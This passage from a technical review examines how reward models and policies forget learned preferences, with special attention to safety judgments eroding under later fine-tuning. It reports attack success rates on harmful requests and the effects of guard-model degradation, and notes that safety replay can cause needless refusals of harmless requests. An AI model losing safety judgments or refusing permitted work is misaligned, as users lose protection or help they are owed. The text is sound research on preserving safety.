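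Forgetting could also cause errors in the second version. When a reward model loses a preference, its score for the good answer drops from one version to the next, just as an overrated answer's score drops when retraining corrects it. The method would treat the good answer's drop as a correction and push the policy further from that answer.

### Missing data and lost knowledge

In alignment collapse, as Gauthier and colleagues describe it, the reward model misjudges answers because it never received labels on them. In forgetting, the reward model learned from the labels, but later training undid the result. New comparisons fix alignment collapse, while forgetting calls for protecting old ones. Scoring the same pair with every earlier version of the reward model can distinguish the two problems. If any earlier version ranked the pair correctly, the current mistake is due to forgetting.

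The two failures can overlap. In the small simulation, the reward model trained on a buffer of the newest examples. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 examples didn't reliably prevent collapse, but keeping the full history brought standard training close to the best possible result. Keeping old examples adds no new labels, so with the smaller buffers the reward model had probably forgotten corrections it had learned.

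That result doesn't rule out small buffers in general. The simulation produced five examples in each of 4,000 steps, so a buffer of 500 covered only the last 100 steps. A random sample of 500 from the whole history would have covered far more of the policy's path and might have worked better.

### A reward predictor that remembered

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested the parts of an agent separately to find out which forget. The agent solved small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key to open a door or getting past lava. Its world model predicts the results of actions, including rewards. Its actor chooses the actions and learns from episodes that the world model simulates. The world model's reward predictor corresponds roughly to a reward model, and the actor to a policy.

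The agent learned four tasks in sequence and kept all its earlier experience for replay. By the end, the actor's average return on the second task was 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. Nijjer tested the reward predictor by subtracting its average prediction at unrewarded steps from its average at successful steps. This difference was 99%, 106% and 101% of what it had been just after the agent learned the task. The predictor also predicted no false rewards when the actor later failed.

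Replaying earlier data determined whether the actor retained the earlier task. In a two-task test without replay, the actor's return on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0.00, 0.27 and 0.12, and Nijjer reports that the world model's representation of that task was completely overwritten. Freezing the actor while the world model kept training didn't help, because the representation the actor relied on kept changing. The same could happen to a reward model. Freezing its last layer, or penalizing changes to that layer alone, won't preserve an earlier preference if the layers below continue to train.

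The intact world model was enough to restore the lost skill. Nijjer froze it, let the actor practise in simulated episodes, and trained the actor to imitate the quarter that the world model rated highest. This restored the return to between 0.85 and 0.92 in all three runs, while reinforcement learning with the same frozen world model failed in all three. Meta also used imitation of highly scored answers to repair its policy's rhymes. Imitation might work on the policies that Wolf and colleagues could not recover with reinforcement learning, if those policies still produce some good answers to imitate.

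Only part of this applies to reward models trained on human preferences. Reaching the goal in a grid world is an objective fact, whereas annotators disagree about answers and sometimes change their minds. The test averaged over clear successes and steps without rewards, so it could miss the loss of a rare or subtle judgment. The agent also replayed its full history, so the result supports retraining on all the data, as Meta does, more than keeping a small buffer. Nijjer used a 17-million-parameter world model and makes no claims about larger domains.

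### When old labels mislead

In the simulations of Wolf and colleagues and of Gauthier and colleagues, the true preferences never change, so discarding an old label can save computation but can't improve accuracy. Real preferences do change, however. Suppose 3,000 old labels favour a curt refusal over a careful partial answer, and 1,000 recent labels favour the partial answer. A reward model that weights all the labels equally will score the refusal higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The partial answer will score higher only if the developer cuts the weight of each old label to less than a third of the weight of a recent one.

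Son and colleagues do this automatically with a discount that multiplies a comparison's weight by $\gamma$ for each step of age. They apply it to direct preference optimization, which scores an answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. They also prove an upper bound on the method's regret, the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best policy for current preferences.

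Let $\theta^*_t$ be the parameters that match people's preferences at step $t$, and let $B$ be a known limit on their total movement over $T$ steps. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert \le B, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}, \qquad \text{regret} = \tilde{O}\!\left(d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. More drift calls for a lower $\gamma$ and so faster discounting. In their synthetic test, the parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps with eight features, for which the formula gives $\gamma = 0.94$. A comparison 33 steps older than the newest then has about 12% of its weight.

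The bound allows a sudden or gradual change, but halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bounds for fixed preferences. It also assumes fixed features, a linear model and a similar number of comparisons at every step. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound rises as data accumulates.

Discounting helped most when preferences changed a lot. In one test, the labels gradually shifted from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting was over 60% accurate on current preferences, compared with about 55% for standard training. When the change was sudden and close to the present, its advantage was as much as 20 points. But on UltraFeedback, the two methods did about equally well when up to 70% of the pairs had changed labels. A guideline revision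 that reverses a few per cent of labels is a much smaller change, so it gives little reason to discount the whole dataset.

### Why safety judgments may need an exemption

Son and colleagues also simulated a switch from helpfulness labels to safety labels. They set $\gamma$ using the known date of the switch, which left every label from before the switch with less than 1% of full weight. This worked well because the newest labels were the safety labels. If the safety comparisons come first, discounting nearly removes them, much as decay does with accumulated curvature. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used for UltraFeedback, 2,000 safety pairs from the first of 100 steps carry only as much weight as 12 new pairs.

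The regret guarantee gives little protection against this, because regret is an average over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 asks about nerve gas, a policy can answer all such prompts badly with almost no effect on its regret. The proof also assumes that every step has enough data, but a rare safety topic may have no data for many rounds.

A simple exemption gives each pair its own weight in the loss:

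$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for confirmed safety pairs} \\ \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} & \text{for all other pairs} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_i$ is the step at which an annotator labelled pair $i$. A pair is confirmed if annotators have upheld its label under the current guidelines.

The exemption also gives safety pairs a growing share of the total weight. If they make up 5% of every batch and $\gamma$ is 0.95, they account for 21% of the weight after 100 steps. That could make the reward model favour needless refusals, so the developer may want to scale down all the safety weights by the same factor, which limits their total weight without giving older judgments less weight than newer ones.

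## Training on one preference after another

Developers often train on different preferences in turn. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes a policy that was trained first on broad preferences and then on preferences about long research tasks. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how training on a second preference affects the one learned first. The earlier preference weakened, held steady or grew stronger, depending on the two preferences involved.

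### A policy that doubles as a reward model

The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a reward $r$, the best policy under that goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

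where $\beta$ sets how strongly the goal discourages movement and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $r$ gives the reward that a policy implies. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

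Training then minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, the same loss as for a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, calls the result an implicit reward function.

The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about reward models. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones that had the same data, loss and underlying language model. The implicit ones relied more on superficial cues in the wording and tended to generalize worse. An ordinary reward model might also forget less, or forget different things.

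### One reference for every stage

Bhandari and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only adapters, which are small added matrices, with about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the total. In each stage, they made one pass over at most 9,000 pairs. The second stage continued from the end of the first, with no replay of earlier pairs and no penalty on changing the model beyond the one implicit in DPO.

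During training, the reference was the model at the start of the current stage. For evaluation, the team scored every stage against the original model instead. The choice matters because the margin at the end of the second stage is a sum:

$$m_{\text{stage 2 vs original}} = m_{\text{stage 2 vs stage 1}} + m_{\text{stage 1 vs original}}$$

In one run, the average helpfulness margin was 0.731 after the first stage and 0.228 after the second. Measured relative to the stage 1 model, the second margin would have been −0.503, wrongly suggesting that the model now favoured the less helpful answers. Accuracy measured this way would be even more misleading, because a pair whose margin rose to 5 in the first stage and fell to 4 in the second would count as wrong, although the model still ranks the more helpful answer well above the other.

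Accuracy is the share of pairs that the implicit reward model ranks correctly when the original model is the reference. The original model's margins relative to itself are all zero, so it scores 50% by definition. An ordinary reward model needs no reference, so developers can compare its margins directly from round to round.

### Four settings, in both orders

The four settings differ in how the two preferences relate. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, whose two halves share almost no prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two qualities, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The team used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, to build pairs that reward verbosity (more detail) or coherence, and UltraFeedback to build pairs that reward instruction following or honesty.

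The table shows accuracy on the preference that came first. The last column shows how accurate a model trained only on the other preference is on this one. Those figures come from the first stage of training in the opposite order.

| Dataset | Order of training | Margin, stage 1 → 2 | Accuracy, stage 1 → 2 | Trained on the other preference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
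| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
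| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

Training on HH-RLHF caused forgetting in both orders, but much more when harmlessness came second. Helpfulness then lost 69% of its margin, compared with a 24% loss for harmlessness in the reverse order. Accuracy stayed above 50%, so neither preference was completely forgotten.

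Bhandari and colleagues attribute the steady harmlessness accuracy in PKU-SafeRLHF to the strength of the training signal. It may also have stayed steady because the second stage partly retaught the old preference, since training on that dataset's helpfulness pairs alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5% (last column). The result therefore doesn't show that a strong safety preference would survive training that conflicts with it.

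Accuracy on the earlier preference fell by 6 to 11 points in the five runs where training on the other preference alone gave 38% to 51% (last column). It held or rose slightly in the three runs where that figure was 74% or more. Eight runs on one model are too few to establish a rule, but the check is easy to repeat. Before updating a reward model, a developer can train a fresh copy on only the new pairs and test it on the old ones. A result near or below 50% means that the new data provide no support for the old preferences. Bai and colleagues' ordinary reward models also scored below chance on HH-RLHF, so such results aren't peculiar to implicit rewards.

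The average margin can be misleading on its own. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled after harmlessness training, but accuracy fell by 10 points. The margins of a minority of pairs must have grown a great deal while those of many others fell below zero.

### Gains and losses behind an average

Bhandari and colleagues tracked each held-out pair from one stage to the next to see which pairs changed. They used a simpler margin, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model. They divided the pairs into quartiles by their margin at the end of the first stage. The lowest quartile contains the hardest pairs for the model, and the highest contains those with the most confident predictions. In the table, a negative number means the margin fell.

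| First preference, then second | Average change | Lowest quartile | Highest quartile | Pairs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful (HH-RLHF) | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| Helpful, harmless (HH-RLHF) | −0.042 | 0.000 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| Verbosity, coherence | +0.023 | −0.011 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| Coherence, verbosity | +0.004 | +0.035 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
| Harmless, helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | +0.080 | +0.032 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
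| Helpful, harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | +0.024 | +0.017 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| Instructions, honesty | +0.314 | +0.106 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| Honesty, instructions | +0.332 | +0.019 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

A stable average can hide forgetting, as it did for coherence. After training on verbosity, the average coherence margin was almost unchanged, but more than half of the pairs had lost margin. Gains on the hardest pairs offset losses on the pairs the model had ranked most confidently.

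The loss of confident judgments was largest for helpfulness in HH-RLHF, where the highest quartile lost 0.093 and the lowest lost nothing. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since a pair can land in the highest quartile partly because the first stage happened to overshoot on it, and such pairs tend to fall back after any further training. That can't explain the opposite pattern in PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, where the pairs judged most confidently gained the most. High confidence alone therefore doesn't determine whether a preference is kept or forgotten, and its effect depends on what the new data reward.

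The choice of margin also matters. After coherence training, the verbosity preference weakened when measured against a fixed reference, and accuracy fell by 6 points, but the per-token margin rose for 61% of pairs. Length is one likely reason, since the preferred answers in that setting are usually longer and averaging per token removes the effect of length. This ambiguity doesn't arise for an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The quartile analysis would be easy to apply to such a model, and it would be worth running separately on the safety pairs. Bhandari and colleagues don't report how many pairs changed from the right ranking to the wrong one, which is the number a developer would most want.

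### Gradients almost at right angles

An obvious explanation for forgetting is direct conflict, in which each step that improves the new preference pushes against the old one. To test this, the team paused at intervals during the second stage and computed two gradients at the current parameters, one from the new pairs and one from a fixed batch of old pairs. It then measured the cosine of the angle between them:

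$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{new}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

A value of −1 means that the gradients directly oppose each other, 0 means that they are at right angles, and 1 means that they point the same way. The averages in the eight runs were between −0.007 and +0.028. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the changes, and suggest indirect causes such as drift and no further exposure to the old data.

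If the measurement is right, a projection like the one in HPSv3++ would have almost nothing to remove. The old loss could still rise through curvature, because a long movement can increase it even if each step starts in a direction where that loss is flat. A curvature penalty or replay would resist that movement.

However, the cosine seems too insensitive to rule out conflict. In UltraFeedback, training on honesty raised the margin for following instructions from 8.2 to 15.1, so the two preferences clearly had a lot in common. Yet the cosine was only +0.004 in that run and −0.001 in the opposite order. Since it didn't detect such strong agreement, it could also miss strong conflict.

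Noise in small batches may explain why the measured cosine is so close to zero. The gradient of a batch is the average gradient over all the data plus a random part that depends on which pairs are in the batch. In a space with 84 million dimensions, two unrelated random parts are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the average makes up a tenth of the length of each batch gradient, the measured cosine is a hundredth of the true one, and a reading of −0.007 corresponds to −0.7 between the averages. Larger batches, or an average over many of them, would help settle the question.

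The team also compared the adapter's parameters after the first stage with their change during the second, and again found the two at right angles. The adapter's length after the first stage was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, close to the length of about 48.9 expected before any training under the usual random initialization for such adapters. The comparison was therefore mostly between the second stage's change and random starting values, which would be at right angles whatever the first stage had taught, so the result adds little.

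Bhandari and colleagues caution that their evidence covers only adapter parameters and one model. Training changed only the adapter, so the gradients cover every parameter that could have caused the changes in these runs. It is less clear whether the finding holds when training changes the whole network, as it often does for reward models.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) uses "conflict" in another sense, for cases where old and new values disagree about what the model should do. It argues that this preference conflict, not merely forgetting, is the key problem when the goals of training change over time. The HH-RLHF experiment contained no pairs with reversed labels, so it did not test this kind of conflict.

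### Methods that try to keep earlier preferences

Bhandari and colleagues studied forgetting when nothing is done to prevent it. Three earlier methods try to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues developed CPPO for reinforcement learning. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), from a related team, followed with a method that needs no reinforcement learning. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the most recent of the three. All three papers include a comparison with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The table's rows use different scales, and higher is better in all of them.

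| Method | What it constrains | Final score, method / EWC | Backward transfer, method / EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | Probabilities of highly scored answers | 3.207 / 2.801 | +0.161 / −0.040 |
| COPR | Relative probabilities of stored answers | 0.778 / 0.736 | −0.019 / −0.013 |
| LifeAlign | Overlap with earlier parameter updates | 37.67 / 26.09 | +0.91 / −8.75 |

COPR stores a small sample of old prompts, each with several answers and the relative probabilities that the policy should give them. During later training, it constrains the mismatch with these targets to stay at or below its level at the start of the stage. If the mismatch exceeds that level, the weight on the constraint rises automatically. The targets are bounded, whereas replay with DPO keeps widening the margin between the two answers in each stored pair, which made the policy's answers noticeably more repetitive in the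 tests.

The policy learned first from comparisons of chat answers, then from comparisons of summaries, and finally learned to complete film reviews positively. EWC forgot slightly less than COPR but ended with a lower overall score. The EWC version was trained only to imitate the best answers, without the rejected ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Among the versions trained this way, backward transfer was −0.043 without a penalty, −0.024 with a penalty that resists all movement equally, and −0.013 with EWC. Even diagonal curvature therefore seems to protect old preferences better than weighting all parameters equally, although the last two figures are only about two standard deviations apart.

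An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), reported more forgetting for its own method, at −0.029. The result also varied widely with the order of the three tasks, from −0.006 to −0.049.

LifeAlign combines three safeguards against forgetting. It replays a fifth of each earlier dataset, and it multiplies the usual loss by $(1-\sigma(m))^2$, so the model learns almost nothing from pairs it already ranks firmly. After each stage, it also removes the weakest components of the parameter update and halves the part that overlaps with updates from earlier stages. When trained on six datasets in sequence, LifeAlign kept average performance on earlier data slightly above its initial level, while EWC lost almost nine points.

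That gap is partly due to the old data, which EWC didn't have. Li and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by removing their own components one at a time. As judged by a language model, backward transfer was −7.0 with replay alone, −4.5 with the modified loss, about zero with the treatment of updates instead, and +1.3 with everything in place. The treatment of updates accounted for most of the improvement. It would have had little to halve if successive updates were always at right angles, which is another reason to doubt that the small cosines in Bhandari and colleagues' study hold generally. With Mistral as the base model, though, LifeAlign's backward transfer by the same judge was −1.7, slightly worse than CPPO's.

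### An importance penalty on a reward model

CPPO needs no old data. It penalizes changes in the log-probability of answers, with the most weight on answers that the policy is already likely to give and the reward model scores highly. This weighting is essential, because the policy forgot again when the weights were equal. CPPO finished 0.41 points ahead of EWC, but it already led by 0.35 after the first task, so most of its final lead does not come from better retention. The experiments date from 2023 and used models based on GPT-2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

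One smaller result from that work is more useful here because it comes from an ordinary reward model. That model lost 4.7 points on relationship posts after training on other topics, and Zhang and colleagues also ran the same update with a penalty called memory aware synapses. Like EWC, this penalty keeps one importance value per parameter, but it bases that value on how strongly the model's output responds to the parameter instead of on the loss.

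| Reward model after round 2 | Relationships (old) | Other topics (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| With the importance penalty | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The penalty prevented half of the forgetting and barely reduced new learning. On test sets of this size, it preserved about 1,050 more correct rankings of old pairs, with about 50 fewer correct rankings of new ones. It may have helped that the importance values don't come from the loss, so they don't necessarily approach zero when the model is confident. The paper doesn't test EWC or a uniform penalty, so the benefit of this measure of importance is unknown.

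Such a penalty may work less well when successive rounds differ more. In the later COPR experiments, CPPO with this kind of reward model scored 0.742 across the three different tasks, below DPO with replay at 0.758. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the reward model's penalty, though they didn't test it separately. When the rounds were three groups of topics from one collection of forum questions, CPPO scored 0.890, COPR 0.877, and retraining on all the data 0.879. Those three scores are too close to rank, given their variation between runs.

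## Safety judgments under later fine-tuning

Developers also fine-tune finished models on material unrelated to preferences, such as maths problems or legal documents. This can weaken safety even when the new data are harmless. Most of the evidence concerns policies, because researchers can easily count how often a policy refuses. Only one of the studies below, on guard models, tests models that judge safety.

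### Safety as the earlier task

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as a task that a policy learns first and may then forget. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the policy on one of three harmless tasks: school maths, film review sentiment or Python code. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the policy answers unsafely, as judged by a separate model and averaged over three test sets.

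| Method | Attack success after maths | After film reviews | After code | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |

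Learning without forgetting is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another. It runs each new example through a frozen copy of the safety-trained policy and uses a penalty to keep the current policy's final internal state close to the copy's. Gradient projection uses the same rule from Chaudhry and colleagues as HPSv3++. Dark experience replay stores old examples with the safety-trained policy's raw outputs and penalizes the squared difference between those outputs and the current policy's. The default was to store 250 or 500 safety examples, equal to 5% of the number of new examples.

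EWC cut attack success after maths training by only a third, and it more than halved the code score. Alssum and colleagues attributed this to EWC's known difficulty in balancing old and new learning, and dropped it from their later tests. The penalty looks too weak for maths and too strong for code. The researchers kept the training settings fixed across tasks, and if those included the penalty strength $\lambda$, tuning it separately for each task might have helped on maths. Tuning probably wouldn't have brought EWC level with the other methods in the table on code, where it was both less safe and less useful, because a stronger penalty would have lowered the code score further and a weaker one would have let more attacks succeed.

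Neither EWC nor learning without forgetting had old examples to replay, but learning without forgetting did far better on maths and code. It needs no more storage than EWC, which already keeps a copy of the old parameters as its anchor, but it takes more computation because its frozen copy of the old model has to process every new example.

The gradient projection experiment included a comparison that HPSv3++ lacked, though it tested a policy instead of a reward model. With 250 stored examples, projection reduced attack success after maths training from 66.0% to 0.9%. Replay did equally well, so the result doesn't favour projection.

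### When new examples contradict old ones

In a harder test, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and so contradicted the safety training. After maths training, attack success was 76.7% without protection, 16.6% with gradient projection, 5.8% with safety examples mixed in, and 2.3% with dark experience replay, which stores the old policy's outputs as well as the examples. Storing the outputs seems to help a little. The reward-model equivalent would be a batch of new pairs with some labels that reverse confirmed safety judgments.

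Learning without forgetting reached 2.7% in this test, where a tenth of the data was harmful, but 55.6% when the harmful share rose to a fifth. It is unclear how gradually the method fails. Its reported results on maths and film reviews are almost identical with and without the harmful tenth, which is odd enough to suggest an error in one of the tables.

Replay also made the policy refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. After maths training with the harmful tenth, the policy refused 14.4% of these requests with dark experience replay, compared with 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with no protection. The cause may be the replay buffer, which held only harmful requests with refusals, although the original safety data was half harmless. A developer who stores safety pairs for a reward model should therefore also store pairs in which the helpful answer is the right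 one.

Cutting the replay buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay also worked on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, where it held attack success to 7.1% and 4.0%, compared with about 80% without protection.

Dark experience replay would be easy to adapt to a reward model. The developer would store each old pair with its margin $m_{\text{old}}$ and add the penalty

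$$\tfrac{w}{2}\,(m - m_{\text{old}})^2.$$

The penalty computes directly what Liu and Chang's reversed scores only approximate. It also responds more strongly than ordinary replay when the margin on a confident judgment starts to shrink. If a margin falls from 5 to 3, the usual loss has a slope of just 0.05, while the penalty has a slope of 2 at $w = 1$. But the penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes, so the developer should use it only for pairs that annotators have confirmed.

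### Models that judge safety

A guard model classifies requests or answers as harmful or harmless, usually so that another system can block the harmful ones. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions with answers and reported how often each model refused harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with their penalty |
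|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

These figures come from searching the outputs for refusal phrases on 20 prompts, so each prompt is worth five points. A guard model is meant to give a verdict, and a correct verdict of "unsafe" may contain no refusal phrase. That would explain why Llama Guard scored only 5% before fine-tuning, when 90% of its outputs counted as ambiguous. The paper doesn't report classification accuracy, so it can't show how much ordinary fine-tuning reduced it.

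Granite Guardian's collapse may be a numerical failure rather than forgetting. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, and so was the similarity between its states before and after fine-tuning. Both values would be expected if every state in the final layer had become zero. Fewer than 200 parameter updates at a low learning rate would be unlikely to erase the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts so completely.

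The measurements on the other two models are more informative. The distance between average states fell from 11.0 to 7.9 in WildGuard and from 12.3 to 10.0 in Llama Guard. With the penalty, it fell only to 8.6 and 11.3, respectively. WildGuard also produced more harmful text on four sets of test prompts. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, but was 3.6% with the penalty. This rate, too, appears to measure what the guard model writes rather than which requests it fails to flag.

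### A penalty on internal states

The penalty of Hossain and colleagues acts on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of on parameters. Before fine-tuning, they run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the model and extract 32 directions in several layers. The method for choosing directions gives extra weight to the one that separates the two groups' averages. During fine-tuning, the penalty for a safety prompt $x$ is

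$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{32} \hat F_{\ell j}^{\,2}\, \Big( u_{\ell j}^{\top} \big( h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0) \big) \Big)^2,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at the last token, $u_{\ell j}$ is a stored direction, and $\theta_0$ holds the original parameters. The activations can change freely in all other directions.

The paper calls the weights $\hat F$ Fisher information, but their formula contains no gradients. Each weight is the average squared activation along its direction, rescaled so that the weights in a layer average 1. The weights therefore measure how large the activations are, not how much the verdict depends on them. Because the penalty squares the weights, a direction with activations three times as large gets 81 times the weight in the penalty.

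The method also adjusts the strength of the whole penalty every 20 steps. It compares the gradients of the new task and the penalty, and strengthens the penalty if the two conflict. Each adjustment is at most 2.5%, so near-perpendicular gradients like those Bhandari and colleagues measured would barely change the penalty's strength.

The method needs the safety prompts and a frozen copy of the model throughout training, which makes it more like dark experience replay than EWC. Its partial success is therefore better evidence for keeping old examples and outputs than for keeping curvature estimates. The results don't include a version with equal weights, so it is unclear whether the weighting helped.

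Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a penalty on activations alone is insufficient. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, the change in the result is approximately

$$W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0.$$

Holding activations steady on stored prompts still lets $\Delta W$ change the results for other prompts. This is a concern for the guard models, whose 80 prompts included only 38 distinct harmful and 20 distinct harmless ones. Peng and colleagues make the same objection to constraints on weights alone, but it is weaker there because it applies only when some weights remain free. If no layer's weights change, the activations for a given prompt can't change either.

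Peng and colleagues' method penalizes changes in selected activations and also projects weight updates so that they have almost no effect on a layer's response to harmful prompts. The projection uses the same input matrix as Ritter and colleagues' Kronecker-factored penalty, but it sets a fixed limit on updates instead of penalizing them. Peng and colleagues report that four policies were less harmful with this method than with other defences.

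### What guard models suggest about reward models

Despite its weak measurements, the guard-model study is the closest evidence on what fine-tuning does to a reward model's safety judgments. Both kinds of model evaluate text, and a reward model computes its score from the internal state at the end of the answer, much like the state that Hossain and colleagues measured. If the final layer has weights $v$, the average score gap between harmless and harmful text is

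$$v^{\top}(\mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is an average state. In WildGuard, the distance between the averages shrank by 28%. With a fixed final layer, the largest possible score gap would shrink by the same proportion.

However, WildGuard's two groups remained about as easy to tell apart. The distance between them, relative to the spread within each group, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01. If the same held for a reward model, refitting only the last layer on safety pairs might recover much of the lost margin.

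A normal round of reward model updates is also less disruptive than this fine-tuning. The guard models learned to answer general instructions, which is a different task from judging, while a reward model trained on new preference pairs still produces scores and uses the same loss function. The guard models' decline is therefore more a warning about fine-tuning a reward model for another task than an estimate of how much it forgets in a typical round.

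### Flat regions and steep directions

Curvature penalties assume that important old behaviour lies where the old loss is steep. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) write that safety behaviours often sit in "fragile, low-curvature regions of parameter space". This fits with reward models, where confident pairs also have low curvature. Yet their method for policies, AlignGuard-LoRA, penalizes movement along the directions with the highest Fisher values.

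The method computes the empirical Fisher matrix $F$ from the loss on the new task and keeps the steepest directions, which together account for 80% of the total. It then splits the update to the weights into a part $\Delta W_A$ within those directions and a remainder $\Delta W_T$. The part within them carries the penalty

$$\lambda_A \left\lVert F^{1/2}\, \Delta W_A \right\rVert^2.$$

The remainder has a separate penalty meant to stabilize learning, and another term discourages overlap between the two parts.

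Das and colleagues address the tension by arguing that safety may sit in a flat region and still be vulnerable to movement along steep directions. In support, they report that when they moved the model along one direction at a time, refusals fell more in directions with higher Fisher values. However, the paper elsewhere places safety behaviours in "high-curvature directions", so its account of the geometry is inconsistent.

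Both statements could be true if they refer to different losses. The loss on safety data may be flat near the starting point while the loss on the new task is steep. Fine-tuning usually pushes hardest where the task loss is steep, so a penalty there might keep the policy in the flat region. But the penalty would restrain learning of the new task in general, regardless of which parameters safety depends on. In the paper's illustration, the Fisher matrix has values of 9 and 1 for two parameters. If refusals depended on the parameter with the value of 1, the penalty would mostly restrain the other one.

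On one Llama 3 model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful prompts refused from 91.3% to 71.4%, while AlignGuard-LoRA ended at 92.3%. Das and colleagues describe this as halving the drift, but halving the drop would have left the rate at about 81%, and by these figures there was no loss. A separate table lists a refusal drift of 7.4% for the best version. Even if the improvement is real, it shows only that the whole method preserved refusals. A direct test of whether the choice of directions matters would compare the same penalty applied to the steepest directions of the task loss, the steepest directions of the safety loss, the flattest directions and random ones.

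### Losses that add up

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, compute the Fisher matrix from safety examples instead. On average across the adapter layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature, while random training data produced no such concentration. Safety examples therefore have a few steep directions for this policy. This may be compatible with the low curvature of confident preference pairs, because a refusal is many words long and a policy is rarely certain of every word, which may keep the gradients from vanishing.

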